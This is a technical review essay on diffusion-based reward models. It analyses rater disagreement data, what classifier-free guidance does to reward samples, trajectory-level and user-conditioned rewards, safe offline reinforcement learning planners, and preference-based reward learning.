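Wide disagreement means ratings that span at least 2 points in HelpSteer2 and votes for both answers in MultiPref. A HelpSteer2 answer is polarised if it has both low and high ratings. Disagreement depends on the attribute being rated. For harmlessness, the MultiPref raters agreed completely in 87.11% of cases.

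Much of this disagreement is a matter of taste, such as whether a long answer is better than a short one, and more careful rating would not remove it. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of pairs on which raters disagreed and found by hand that answer length contributed to the disagreement in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, while errors contributed in only 24% and 14%.

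The counts are less informative about whether raters form separate camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, warn that statistical tests for two peaks are unstable with around five raters per item. Suppose opinions about an answer have a single peak, with 40% of people rating it 2, 30% rating it 0 or 1, and 30% rating it 3 or 4. Three randomly chosen raters would give both low and high ratings 38% of the time, and four would do so 55% of the time. Four raters can also miss a real split. If 80% of people love an answer and 20% hate it, all four will agree 41% of the time. So the 24.34% figure is good evidence of wide disagreement, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the answers have two-peaked ratings.

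### The distance between samples and ratings

Wang and colleagues treated each HelpSteer2 answer's ratings as a small histogram and measured how far DRM-Multi's samples were from it. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model puts all its samples at 3 and every rater chose 4, the distance is 1 point. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the L1 distance instead compare the probabilities rating by rating, so they count a 3 in place of a 4 as no better than a 0 in place of a 4. Lower is better on all three:

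| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM-Multi | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Global prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Global Gaussian | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single point | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

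The global prior predicts the same histogram of ratings for every answer. DRM does better than it on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, DRM has a lower Wasserstein distance but does worse on the other two measures. DRM puts its samples in roughly the right part of the scale, but it is no better than a fixed histogram at predicting what share of raters will choose each correctness rating. DRM places about 45% of its probability at the wrong ratings for helpfulness and 50% for correctness, calculated as half the L1 distance.

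Some of this distance is unavoidable because there are so few raters. If exactly half of all people would rate an answer 0 and half would rate it 4, four raters will often split 3 to 1 or agree completely, so even the true distribution has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.75 from their ratings. Most answers divide people less than this, so their unavoidable distance is lower. Without an estimate of that distance, it's hard to say how good 0.804 is.

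None of the baselines is a trained reward model with a different kind of head. A regressor with a fixed bell curve around each prediction would also shift its distribution up for good answers and down for bad ones, and it might achieve much of DRM's improvement in Wasserstein distance. The single-point row may also contain a mistake, because its first two helpfulness figures are identical to those of the global Gaussian, although the two baselines have very different Jensen–Shannon divergences on correctness.

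### Peaks where raters agree

Wang and colleagues then rounded DRM's samples to the 0–4 scale and called an output multimodal if the samples fell in separate regions of the scale. For helpfulness, 37.6% of outputs were multimodal when the human ratings differed by at most 1 point. The share rose to 55.5% when the ratings differed by at least 2 points and to 63.2% when raters were polarised. The shares for correctness were almost the same, at 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

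The trend is real but too weak to identify divisive answers reliably. Combined with the counts of human disagreement, these shares imply that about 45% of DRM's helpfulness outputs are multimodal, and that nearly half of those are for answers on which raters differed by at most 1 point. Raters are polarised on 24% of answers overall, and on about 34% of answers with multimodal outputs.

Some of the 37.6% may reflect real disagreement that three to five raters were too few to show. The definition of a peak could also explain part of it. If DRM puts 5% of its probability in a separate region, at least one of 32 samples will fall there 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues mention no minimum share of samples that a region must contain, so a few stray samples may make an output count as multimodal.

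The rest may be false peaks, which guidance can create. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact formula for a simple case in which the conditional distribution is an equal mix of two equally wide bell curves and the unconditional distribution is a single bell curve of the same width, centred midway between them. Guidance first multiplies the distance between the two curves by the guidance scale, but their width by only the square root of that scale. A second effect then pulls the samples back towards the middle.

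If the two curves start 1.6 standard deviations apart, they overlap so much that their mix has a single peak. At DRM's guidance scale of 7, the formula gives two peaks about 7 of the original standard deviations apart, and the density midway between them is about a third of its value at the peaks. An answer with mild, single-peaked disagreement could therefore look polarised. This example shows how false peaks could arise, but not how many of DRM's peaks are false, because DRM's unconditional distribution covers ratings of all kinds of answers and need not be a narrow bell curve.

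### What guidance and extra steps do to the samples

Guidance can also hide real disagreement. In *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, Peng and Ma (2026) sampled from a two-dimensional distribution with eight clusters, using the exact formula for the flow to rule out training errors. When they conditioned on two neighbouring clusters with true shares of 68% and 32%, a guidance scale of 3 changed the shares to 83% and 17% and cut the variance within each cluster by nearly half. With three equal clusters in a row, the middle one received 69% of the samples. If rewards behave similarly, guidance could make an even three-way split among raters look like a consensus.

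The shift to 83% isn't what the usual description of guidance predicts, and *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) also disputes that description. If guidance strengthens whatever distinguishes the condition from the data as a whole, the two clusters' shares should hardly change, because their ratio is also 68 to 32 in the whole dataset. It is therefore difficult to work backwards from guided samples to the original shares.

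Guidance may be particularly likely to distort rewards because they consist of so few numbers. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kind of two-cluster distribution in 2 and 200 dimensions. Guidance pushed the samples too far out and narrowed their spread in 2 dimensions, but had almost no such effect in 200. An image has thousands of dimensions, while DRM-Pref's reward has 1 and DRM-Multi's has 19.

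Sampling at a guidance scale of 1 would avoid these distortions, but DRM then ranks answers much less accurately. Wang and colleagues' full results on RewardBench v2 cover both versions of DRM (accuracy in per cent):

| Setting | DRM-Multi | DRM-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance 1, 10 steps | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| Guidance 3.5, 10 steps | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| Guidance 7, 10 steps (default) | 65.6 | 65.7 |
| Guidance 14, 10 steps | 57.6 | 62.4 |
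| Guidance 7, 5 steps | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Guidance 7, 50 steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| Guidance 7, 100 steps | 49.4 | 61.0 |

At a guidance scale of 1, the average of 32 samples should be close to the mean of the learned distribution. If that distribution were accurate, its mean should rank answers about as well as a regressor does. Yet DRM-Multi's accuracy of 57.6% is 5 points below FsfairX's. The learned distribution may be inaccurate, or 32 samples may be too few, since without guidance the differences between answers may be small compared with the sampling noise. Scoring the same answers at scale 1 with several hundred samples would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

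It is even stranger that accuracy falls with more steps. Extra randomness is unlikely to be the cause, because the average of 32 DRM-Multi samples at 50 steps still ranks answers less accurately than a single sample at 10 steps (51.3% against 56.5%).

Peng and Ma suggest a possible cause in their work on images. At a guidance scale of 1.5, raising the number of network evaluations from 20 to 50 improved the FID of generated photographs from 3.58 to 2.39. At a scale of 2.5, the same change worsened FID from 6.22 to 6.52. They think extra steps remove numerical error and so expose the distortion caused by guidance, though they say their results don't establish this. The same thing may happen in DRM, whose guidance scale is much higher. DRM-Pref doesn't fully fit the pattern, since its accuracy partly recovers at 100 steps. A run with 50 steps at scale 1 would show whether guidance is the cause.

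These results make it unsafe to read DRM's histogram as a distribution of human opinion. If 30% of the sampled rewards are low, the share of people who would rate the answer low may not be 30%. This conclusion is an inference from ranking accuracy and simple mathematical examples, since Wang and colleagues measured the distance to human ratings for only one version of DRM's output and don't report how that distance changes with guidance or step count.

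### What one label per answer can teach

Even a perfectly trained model without guidance could generate rewards with two peaks for an answer on which raters agree. DRM-Multi's training data contain only one set of labels per answer, so the model can learn how opinions vary only by pooling labels from answers it treats as similar. The two peaks may then reflect differences between those answers rather than between raters.

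*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about X-rays. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half of all doctors would recommend a cast. Or the model may be unable to distinguish two kinds of scan, one that clearly calls for a cast and one that clearly doesn't. If each scan has only one label, both situations produce the same training data, so no method can tell them apart.

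In DRM, the frozen encoder could cause this confusion. If it gives nearly the same internal state to correct and incorrect solutions of a difficult problem, the diffusion head will learn a peak for each, and the histogram will have two peaks even if all the raters agree about every solution.

A second independent label for each input shows whether raters really disagree or the model is confused. If doctors are evenly split on each scan, two labels for the same scan will differ half the time, but if doctors agree and the model has confused two kinds of scan, the labels will always match. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. The model predicts two independent responses to the same input and can use one to predict the other. If the first response improves its prediction of the second, the model is missing information that the input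 could have supplied. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for regression, where single labels reveal only the total uncertainty.

The same approach could work with a diffusion reward model whose head generates two raters' scores for the same answer together. The model could train on HelpSteer2's individual ratings. A strong correlation between the two scores would indicate uncertainty about the answer, while a wide spread with little correlation would mean that the model predicted disagreement between the raters.

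Some attributes need repeated ratings more than others. *Poolwise* (2026) measured the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater against the other raters and found 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. One person's coherence rating is therefore a weak predictor of the ratings others would give.

### When a histogram is enough

For one rating on a five-point scale, a head that outputs five probabilities already covers every possible distribution, with no sampling and no guidance.

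Zhang and colleagues trained such a head on HelpSteer2's individual ratings. To find pairs of answers that divided raters, they multiplied the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random divisive pair above a random pair on which raters agree, so guessing scores 0.5. The histogram head scored 0.648, and their best Gaussian head scored 0.582. Scalar models, which could use only the gap between two scores, did no better than guessing, at 0.48 to 0.49. The histogram head was slightly worse than the Gaussian head at predicting which answer people preferred (65.9% accuracy against 68.4%).

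The figures for DRM's multimodal helpfulness outputs imply an AUROC of about 0.62 for detecting polarised answers. This result is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' result, which concerns pairs of answers rather than single answers, but the two suggest that a diffusion head has no obvious advantage over a head that outputs five probabilities. A fair comparison would train both heads on the same encoder and ratings, then measure how far each head's predictions are from the ratings of held-out answers.

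Rater disagreement may be hard for either kind of head to predict from the text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin trained small networks to predict the distribution of human ratings for offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 across their datasets and training losses, and a network that predicted only the variance did about as well as those that predicted full distributions. Their models also tended to underestimate strong opposition.

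They measured that opposition with an index that suits small groups of raters:

Opposition = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. An even split between low and high gives 1, a 3 to 1 split gives 0.5, and a consensus gives 0. Computing the index for both DRM's samples and the human ratings would compare their degrees of disagreement, and a few stray samples would have little effect.

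A simpler Gaussian model, described in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), can also learn from several votes on the same pair. It trains on the share of annotators who prefer each answer, whereas standard training uses only the majority's choice. The model can learn how divisive an answer is, although a single bell curve can't represent two opposing groups of raters.

The case for diffusion is stronger when the reward has many related attributes. A full histogram over 19 attributes, each rated on a five-point scale, would need about 19 trillion cells. Nineteen separate histograms need only 95 probabilities, but they lose the relationships between attributes, which a diffusion head can preserve by generating all 19 scores together.

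A head could also do this without diffusion by drawing the attributes one at a time, each from a five-way histogram that depends on the values already drawn. That would take 19 short steps, compared with DRM's 10 denoising steps, and would not need to approximate the shape of each rating's distribution.

Wang and colleagues' results don't yet show that DRM benefits from modelling attributes jointly. The researchers compared helpfulness and correctness with human ratings separately, and DRM-Multi averages its attributes into one score before ranking answers. A more direct test would be to compare the correlation between helpfulness and correctness in DRM's samples with the correlation in the individual HelpSteer2 ratings.

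### What the spread is good for

The spread of the samples can be useful even if it doesn't match human disagreement. Abstaining on the least certain 30% of cases raised DRM-Multi's accuracy in all nine of Wang and colleagues' tests, by 0.99 points (on programming problems) to 7.31 points (on RMB's helpfulness pairs). On tasks with many candidate answers, they measured uncertainty by how often the second-ranked answer's sampled reward exceeded the top-ranked answer's.

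The 7.31-point gain means that the rejected 30% of pairs contained about 57% of the errors, though DRM-Multi still chose correctly on about 64% of the rejected pairs. Rejecting more doesn't always improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, accuracy rose from 60.94% to 63.66% with 20% of the questions rejected, but fell to 62.85% with 30% rejected.

Among the tasks that a program can check, the largest gain was 6.20 points, on mathematics problems. Answers to these problems are right or wrong, so a wide spread of rewards can hardly reflect differences in taste. It more likely reflects the model's uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, which can't be separated from disagreement between raters when each answer has only one label.

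Other methods can also be used to decide when to abstain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several, including groups of separately trained models and repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. With most of them, keeping only the most confident half of the scores worked better than random selection, though the gains varied across datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) also found that the best method depended on the case.

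When DRM-Multi had to choose an answer every time, the spread helped much less. Ranking by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations added 0.06 to 0.38 points across nine settings. These settings overlap, since five use the same PPE tasks with different numbers of candidates. On PPE's checkable tasks, DRM-Multi's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 points between random seeds, so the smallest gains could be chance.

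This rule may be more useful for avoiding divisive answers than for raising benchmark accuracy. If an answer splits raters evenly between 0 and 4, its score drops from 2 to 1.2, so an answer that everyone scores 1.5 ranks higher. Whether that is better depends on how much the developer wants to avoid answers that some users hate. PPE's checkable tasks can't measure this because each answer is either right or wrong. A suitable test would have several people rate every candidate answer, then count how often each ranking rule chose an answer that some raters gave a 0.

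## Rewards for whole trajectories, and conditioning on constraints and preferences

DRM treats a chatbot's answer as a single action and gives it a single reward vector. A robot's attempt at a task can run for hundreds of steps, each with its own reward. In their October 2025 survey, Xu and colleagues define a diffusion reward model that generates all these rewards together and can take a goal, a safety limit or a user's preferences as an extra input. Such a model could describe risks that step-by-step models get wrong. However, none of the survey's four example systems generates rewards. Three use diffusion to generate trajectories, and the fourth is a decision transformer.

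### A distribution over reward sequences

For a trajectory τ and a condition c, the model represents the joint distribution of the rewards at every step:

p( r₀, r₁, …, r_T | τ, c )

Training works as it does for a single reward, except that the clean item is now the whole list of rewards, and the network also receives τ and c. Each run of the sampler then produces a complete reward sequence. (Xu and colleagues use the letter t both for the step in the environment and for the noise level. Read literally, their noising formula makes each reward a noisy copy of the one before it, so the two need to be kept apart.)

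Their formulas include the condition c only at sampling time. For c to have any effect, the network must also take it as an input during training, with rewards that vary with c. For example, a model trained only on one user's ratings can't learn another user's preferences.

According to the survey, this approach captures multimodal rewards and long-horizon structure, and it can be conditioned on constraints and preferences. The drawbacks listed there are that training can take a lot of compute and that random rewards may add variance to policy optimisation. The survey supports the benefits with citations rather than measurements, so a small example is a better place to start.

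### One cost and two possible steps

Suppose a robot carries a tray past a glass and bumps the glass exactly once, which incurs a penalty of 1. The bump is equally likely to happen at step 2 or step 3, and the recorded trajectory doesn't show which.

If a trajectory has a cost of 1 at either step 2 or step 3, with equal probability, a regressor that scores each step separately predicts 0.5 for both. A model that samples each step independently gives each one a cost of 1 half the time, so the total is 0 in 25% of samples, 1 in 50% and 2 in 25%. If the safety limit is a total of 1, the samples with a total of 2 show violations that can't happen. A model that samples the two steps jointly produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the total is always 1.

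The denoiser's formula shows how joint sampling avoids the error. If x₂ and x₃ are the noisy costs at the two steps, the best estimate of the clean cost at step 2 is

σ( √ᾱ · (x₂ − x₃) / (1 − ᾱ) )

and the estimate for step 3 is 1 minus this. The two estimates always add up to 1, because each depends on the difference between the steps. Take ᾱ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.9 and x₃ = 0.6. The joint estimates are 0.60 and 0.40, and DDIM moves them to 1 and 0 as the noise falls. Two separate denoisers would estimate 0.68 and 0.59. Both values are above one half, so both steps would end with a cost of 1.

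Independent sampling can also hide real violations. Suppose instead that the robot either bumps the glass at both steps or misses it altogether, again with equal chance. The averages at each step are the same as before, but the total is now 0 or 2. The chance of exceeding the limit of 1 is:

| Model | One bump, at either step | Two bumps or none |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0% | 50% |
| Regression at each step | 0% | 0% |
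| Independent sampling at each step | 25% | 25% |
| Joint sampling | 0% | 50% |

Regression is right in the first case only because its total happens to equal the limit.

### When the joint distribution matters

All of these models give the same expected total cost, which is 1 in both cases. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however the terms depend on each other, and discounting later steps doesn't change this. Knowing how the rewards at different steps are related therefore doesn't help plain reinforcement learning.

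Even in safe reinforcement learning, the averages are often enough. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the policy maximises expected return while keeping expected cost below a limit. In the example, an expected cost of 1 satisfies a limit of 1 even if half the attempts end with a cost of 2. The joint distribution matters when the limit applies to every attempt, or when the developer cares about the worst outcomes.

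The difference can grow with the number of steps. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 1, so the expected total cost is 1 whether or not the steps are independent. If they are independent, about 26% of attempts have a total cost above 1. If instead one attempt in a hundred incurs the cost at every step and the others incur none, only 1% of attempts have a total above 1, but in those it is 100.

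All this assumes that the reward is still uncertain once the trajectory is known. Many simulators compute cost directly from the state and the action, so a complete recording determines every cost, leaving no distribution to model. Uncertainty remains when the recording leaves something out, as with the glass, or when the rewards are human ratings and the raters disagree.

A limit on the total cost doesn't require the whole sequence either. A model that generates only the total, as a single number or a histogram, would give the right answer in both columns of the table. The sequence becomes useful when different parts of an attempt have different limits, which Chen and colleagues' formulation allows, or when training the policy requires identifying which step was responsible for exceeding the limit.

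A reward model also doesn't need the cost limit as an input. Once it generates realistic cost sequences, a developer can count how many exceed 1, 5 or any other limit without retraining the model. Preferences are different because the rewards themselves change from one user to another.

### What the cited systems generate

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which learns from recorded trajectories labelled with the return they achieved. A developer asks for the highest return, and the diffusion model generates a sequence of future states. A second network infers the action that leads from the current state to the next one. The robot takes that action, then the system plans again. The reward is thus an input to the diffusion model, and Ajay and colleagues train no separate reward function.

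*MetaDiffuser* (Ni, Hao and colleagues, 2023) presents a diffusion planner designed to adapt to new tasks, such as running in a new direction, from a small amount of recorded data. An encoder summarises the data as a task context z, and a reward model that isn't a diffusion model predicts the reward for each state, action and z. The gradient of that prediction guides the planner towards trajectories with higher rewards. This shows that a reward model can be conditioned on a task without using diffusion.

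Ni and colleagues also found that reward guidance alone could produce plans the robot couldn't carry out. They added a second gradient that penalises plans whose states don't follow from their actions. In a hopping task with changing physics, this raised the average return from 293 to 357.

*AdaptDiffuser* (Liang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses reward gradients to generate new trajectories, discards the poor ones with a rule-based filter, and fine-tunes the planner on the rest. On a pick-and-place task absent from the original data, it beat Diffuser, an earlier planner, by 27.9%. The reward function guides and filters the data, but the diffusion model doesn't generate that function, contrary to the survey's description of AdaptDiffuser as adapting "diffusion reward models to changing environments".

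The survey's entry for "Safe Reward Diffusion" cites a different kind of system, *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2025), first presented at a workshop in 2024. A decision transformer predicts actions one at a time from the history and a target return. Wang and Zhou relabel its training trajectories using learned value functions, which estimate future reward and cost. Neither the title nor the abstract mentions diffusion. The survey also cites a paper called REDI for the use of reward diffusion in online reinforcement learning, but the title in the survey's reference list describes a model for forecasting time series.

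These citations therefore don't show that anyone has built and tested the model the survey defines. Later work comes closer. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) reports that researchers now use flow matching to model preferences and critics (networks that estimate future return). DRM-Multi is a partial example, since it generates a vector of rewards jointly, but these rewards are for different attributes of one answer rather than for steps in time.

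### From a planner back to a reward model

The survey's confusion is understandable because the two directions are closely related. A reward model represents p(R | τ), the chance of a reward given a trajectory, while Decision Diffuser represents p(τ | R), the chance of a trajectory given a reward. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(τ | R) = p(R | τ) · p(τ) / p(R)

The extra term p(τ) measures how common the trajectory is in the recorded data, and it can change the result considerably. Suppose 90% of recorded attempts pick up a cup by the rim and 10% by the handle. The rim works 20% of the time and the handle 80%, so a reward model would give the handle four times the rim's probability of success. But successful rim grasps make up 18% of all attempts, and successful handle grasps only 8%. A planner that generates successful attempts in the same proportions as the data therefore chooses the handle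 just 31% of the time.

Strong guidance helps because it raises the reward term to a power but leaves p(τ) unchanged. At a guidance scale of 2, the usual approximation gives the handle a 64% share. This exaggeration distorts a reward model's histogram, but it is useful in a planner because the aim there is a good action.

Bayes' rule also works in reverse. If we divide the handle's 31% share among successes by its 10% share of all attempts, then multiply by the overall success rate of 26%, we recover the original 80%. A planner that can generate trajectories both with and without the reward condition therefore contains an implicit reward model, although with diffusion models the recovered value is only approximate. Ajay and colleagues use their planner to choose actions, not to score them.

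Planners that follow a reward gradient fit the same rule if exp(λR) replaces p(R | τ), where λ sets the strength of the preference for reward. Liang and colleagues justify this by treating the exponential of each step's reward as the probability that the step was optimal. The exponential is a valid probability only when the reward is at most zero, but in practice adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which trajectory the planner favours, because only differences in reward matter.

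### Cost gradients and cost budgets

One way to add constraints to a planner is to train a separate network to predict a trajectory's total cost, then shift the trajectory at each denoising step to lower the predicted cost. Making this prediction is difficult because the trajectories are still partly noise. Chen and colleagues compared such predictions with the true cumulative cost on several tasks and found a low, unstable correlation. A planner that relies on these predictions may apply its safety correction at the wrong moment.

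SafeDiffuser uses a more direct method, moving the sampled states back inside the permitted region during denoising, as *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) explains. This suits a rule about individual states, such as a maximum speed, better than a budget for an entire attempt.

The constrained decision transformer takes a target return and a cost budget as inputs. As *CORMA* (2026) describes, the user sets both, and after every step the system subtracts the reward and cost it has just received. If the budget is 10 and a collision has a cost of 3, the next action is conditioned on a budget of 7. But asking for a high return and a low cost doesn't guarantee a plan that achieves both. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found such requests unreliable on difficult datasets with few examples of safe, high-return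 behaviour. Bayes' rule suggests that this is because a sequence model learns little about combinations that its data rarely contain.

Chen and colleagues' own planner, SDGD, treats cost and reward differently. Its target distribution for a cost limit l is

p*(τ | l) ∝ p(τ) · 1[ C(τ) ≤ l ] · exp( λ · R(τ) )

The middle factor is 1 if the trajectory's total cost C(τ) is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose three trajectories are equally common in the data, with costs of 0, 5 and 20 and returns of 1, 2 and 4. With a limit of 10 and λ = 1, the third has zero probability despite its high return. The other two have probabilities proportional to e¹ and e², or about 27% and 73%. If the user raises the limit to 20, the third trajectory becomes the most likely.

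SDGD conditions the diffusion model on the cost limit, using classifier-free guidance, and adds the gradient of an ordinary return predictor. That gradient can undo the safety condition when risky behaviour brings a higher return, as fast driving might. Before training the predictor, Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed penalty from the return of any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps. The robot will carry out these steps before it plans again, so later planning can't correct them.

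SDGD met the cost limit on 36 of 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe behaviour from recorded data. That was more than any method it was compared with, and it had the highest return among the safe methods on 21 tasks. This is good evidence that a diffusion planner can follow a cost limit chosen after training. It isn't a guarantee, since sampling only approximates the target and the planner exceeded the limit on two tasks.

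Chen and colleagues also provide some support for the claim about long horizons. In a diagnostic test, a step-by-step model accumulated errors as it generated longer trajectories, while SDGD, which generates a whole segment at once, accumulated less error. However, the segments consist of states and actions, so the result concerns planning, not reward modelling.

Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on 10,000 block-stacking demonstrations, each of which satisfied one constraint of the form "block A must be higher than block B". At test time, they combined several constraints by adding their guidance terms together. With one constraint, the robot arm succeeded in 58.0% of attempts at stacking the blocks and 62.7% of attempts at rearranging them. With a combination absent from the training data, it succeeded in 60.3% and 67.2%, respectively. The sum is exact only if the constraints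 are independent given the trajectory, but Ajay and colleagues found that it also worked when this was not strictly true, provided the constraints were compatible.

### Reward sequences as a condition for driving

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the survey's definition, but it runs in the opposite direction. It trains a flow-matching model to generate a car's path from a detailed description of the rewards it should receive. In each training scene, a simulator runs 8,192 possible four-second paths and scores each one on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and several other measures. Most other planners of this kind learn to predict the scores from the path instead.

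A single overall score was too vague, since a zero could mean that the car hits another vehicle or that it never moves. High scores were also a problem, because the best paths often pass close to the edge of what is safe. Without further changes, asking for a higher reward made the car's driving worse overall. Li and colleagues therefore replaced two of the safety labels with sequences that give a value for each moment of the path, such as the time left before a projected collision. They also added slight noise to the continuous scores during training so that the model would rely on them less.

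FlowR2A scored 92.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM v1, a benchmark for driving plans, compared with 91.7 for the best earlier system in the paper's comparison. But it still needs a reward model. The generator proposes 60 paths, and a separate regression network predicts their scores and picks the best one. With a single proposal, FlowR2A scored 90.0.

### Attribute strengths as preferences

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *AlignDiff*, which lets a user describe the behaviour they want. They asked people to watch pairs of videos of simulated robots and say which showed more of an attribute, such as speed, stride length or "humanness". They used a version of the Bradley-Terry loss to train a transformer that rates each attribute from 0 to 1 for a whole trajectory. Then they labelled a large set of trajectories with these ratings and trained a diffusion planner on the labelled set.

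A user sets a target for each attribute, and a mask marks the attributes the planner should ignore. For example, a user might request a speed of 0.9 and a humanness of 0.5 and mask out stride length. The planner generates several candidate trajectories, and the transformer picks the one that best matches the request. As in MetaDiffuser, the diffusion model generates behaviour and a regression reward model, here the transformer, scores it.

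Dong and colleagues set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asked people to put the three resulting videos in order. When the attribute ratings were learned from human comparisons, people recovered the intended order 85% of the time. The best alternative, which converted the same ratings into a reward for each step and trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning, averaged 25%. A random order would be correct about 17% of the time.

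A better reward model can't explain the gap, because every method used the same attribute ratings. Some of it may come from information lost in the conversion, since a single step doesn't show attributes such as stride length. The experiment therefore gives some support to scoring whole trajectories, but it doesn't test whether a diffusion model should generate the scores.

### Rewards for a particular user

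AlignDiff lets users choose their own targets, but it measures behaviour on the same scale for everyone. If people disagree about what looks human, the transformer learns a compromise. A reward model conditioned on the user would score the same behaviour differently for different users.

DRM isn't conditioned in this way. Its inputs are the prompt x and the answer y, so even a perfect version would generate ratings from the whole population of raters:

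p(r | x, y) = Σᵤ p(u) · p(r | x, y, u)

Here p(u) is the share of ratings that come from user u. If ratings are split evenly between 0 and 4, the histogram can show both peaks but not which users gave which rating. Adding u to the input would separate the two groups, and one number per user might then be enough. The user's identity would no longer be what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

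Mixing users together also distorts comparisons, for the same reason that independent sampling gave the wrong total cost. Suppose a harsh rater gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 0, and a lenient rater gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer A. If a model draws the two answers' scores independently, it will sometimes compare the harsh rater's 1 for A with the lenient rater's 3 for B. A then wins only 75% of the comparisons, and the uncertainty measure that Wang and colleagues use for DRM is 0.5 even though the raters agree. If the model instead drew a rater first and then drew both scores from that rater, A would win every time.

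Few users provide enough ratings to train a model of their own. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to share most of the model and infer a few numbers for each user from a handful of preferences. Those numbers may be a general summary of the user or weights on a set of shared reward components:

r(x, y, u) = Σₖ wᵤₖ · rₖ(x, y)

For example, suppose a long answer scores 4 for detail and 1 for brevity, while a short answer scores 1 for detail and 3 for brevity. A user who puts 80% of the weight on detail and 20% on brevity values the long answer at 3.4 and the short one at 1.4. A user with the opposite weights values them at 1.6 and 2.6, and so prefers the short answer. A reward model that averages the two users gives the long answer the higher score, 2.5 to 2.0, which is the wrong ranking for the second user.

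*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists recent models of this type, including low-rank reward modelling by Bose and colleagues and reward factorisation by Shenfeld and colleagues, both from 2025. It also examines when differences between users help a system learn what each of them wants. The example suggests they can help, because if every user gave detail and brevity the same weights, the system could learn only the combined score from their choices and couldn't work out how to serve a new user with different tastes.

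DRM-Multi could take a user's own weights without retraining if a developer substituted them for its equal weights. But this wouldn't need diffusion. The expected value of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each attribute, so a regressor with 19 outputs could use the same weights. The attribute ratings would also still be averages over raters, and people may disagree about what counts as helpful.

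*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models struggled to judge answers by individual users' preferences. Higher scores on the benchmark went with better answers, both when a reward model picked the best of several answers and when it supplied the training signal for reinforcement learning. A user-conditioned diffusion head would have to do better on such a test than a regressor with the same user information. The spread of its predictions could be useful for new users if several guesses about their tastes fit the few choices they have made.

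## Learning a reward from preferences between recorded trajectories

AlignDiff turned comparisons of robot videos into ratings for whole trajectories. Offline preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings, needs finer detail because most offline algorithms require a reward for every recorded step. The human raters, however, only say which of two short clips they prefer.

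Diffusion Preference-based Reward (DPR), a method from March 2025, uses a diffusion model to estimate the missing reward for each step. Policies trained on its rewards mostly score higher on simulated walking tasks than policies trained on Bradley-Terry rewards. But much of the gain comes from a few cases where the Bradley-Terry policies collapse and the DPR policies don't, and the experiments don't show that diffusion causes the gain.

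### One vote for dozens of steps

The usual reward model is a small network r(s, a) that scores one step. To score a segment A, which is a short stretch of a trajectory, the model adds up its steps:

R(A) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference R(A) − R(B). The trained model then labels every recorded step with a reward, and an ordinary offline algorithm learns a policy from the labeled data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) still present this as the standard formulation.

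The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which steps led to the preference. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses segments of 25 steps, so each preference covers 50 steps. If the model gives the preferred segment a 60% chance of winning, the loss pushes the reward of each of its steps up with a strength of 0.4, and pushes the reward of each rejected step down equally hard. A stumble in the preferred segment gets the same push as its best step, and the model can separate the two only if similar steps appear in other comparisons. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), who developed the offline method DTR, describe learning accurate step rewards from such preferences as inherently challenging.

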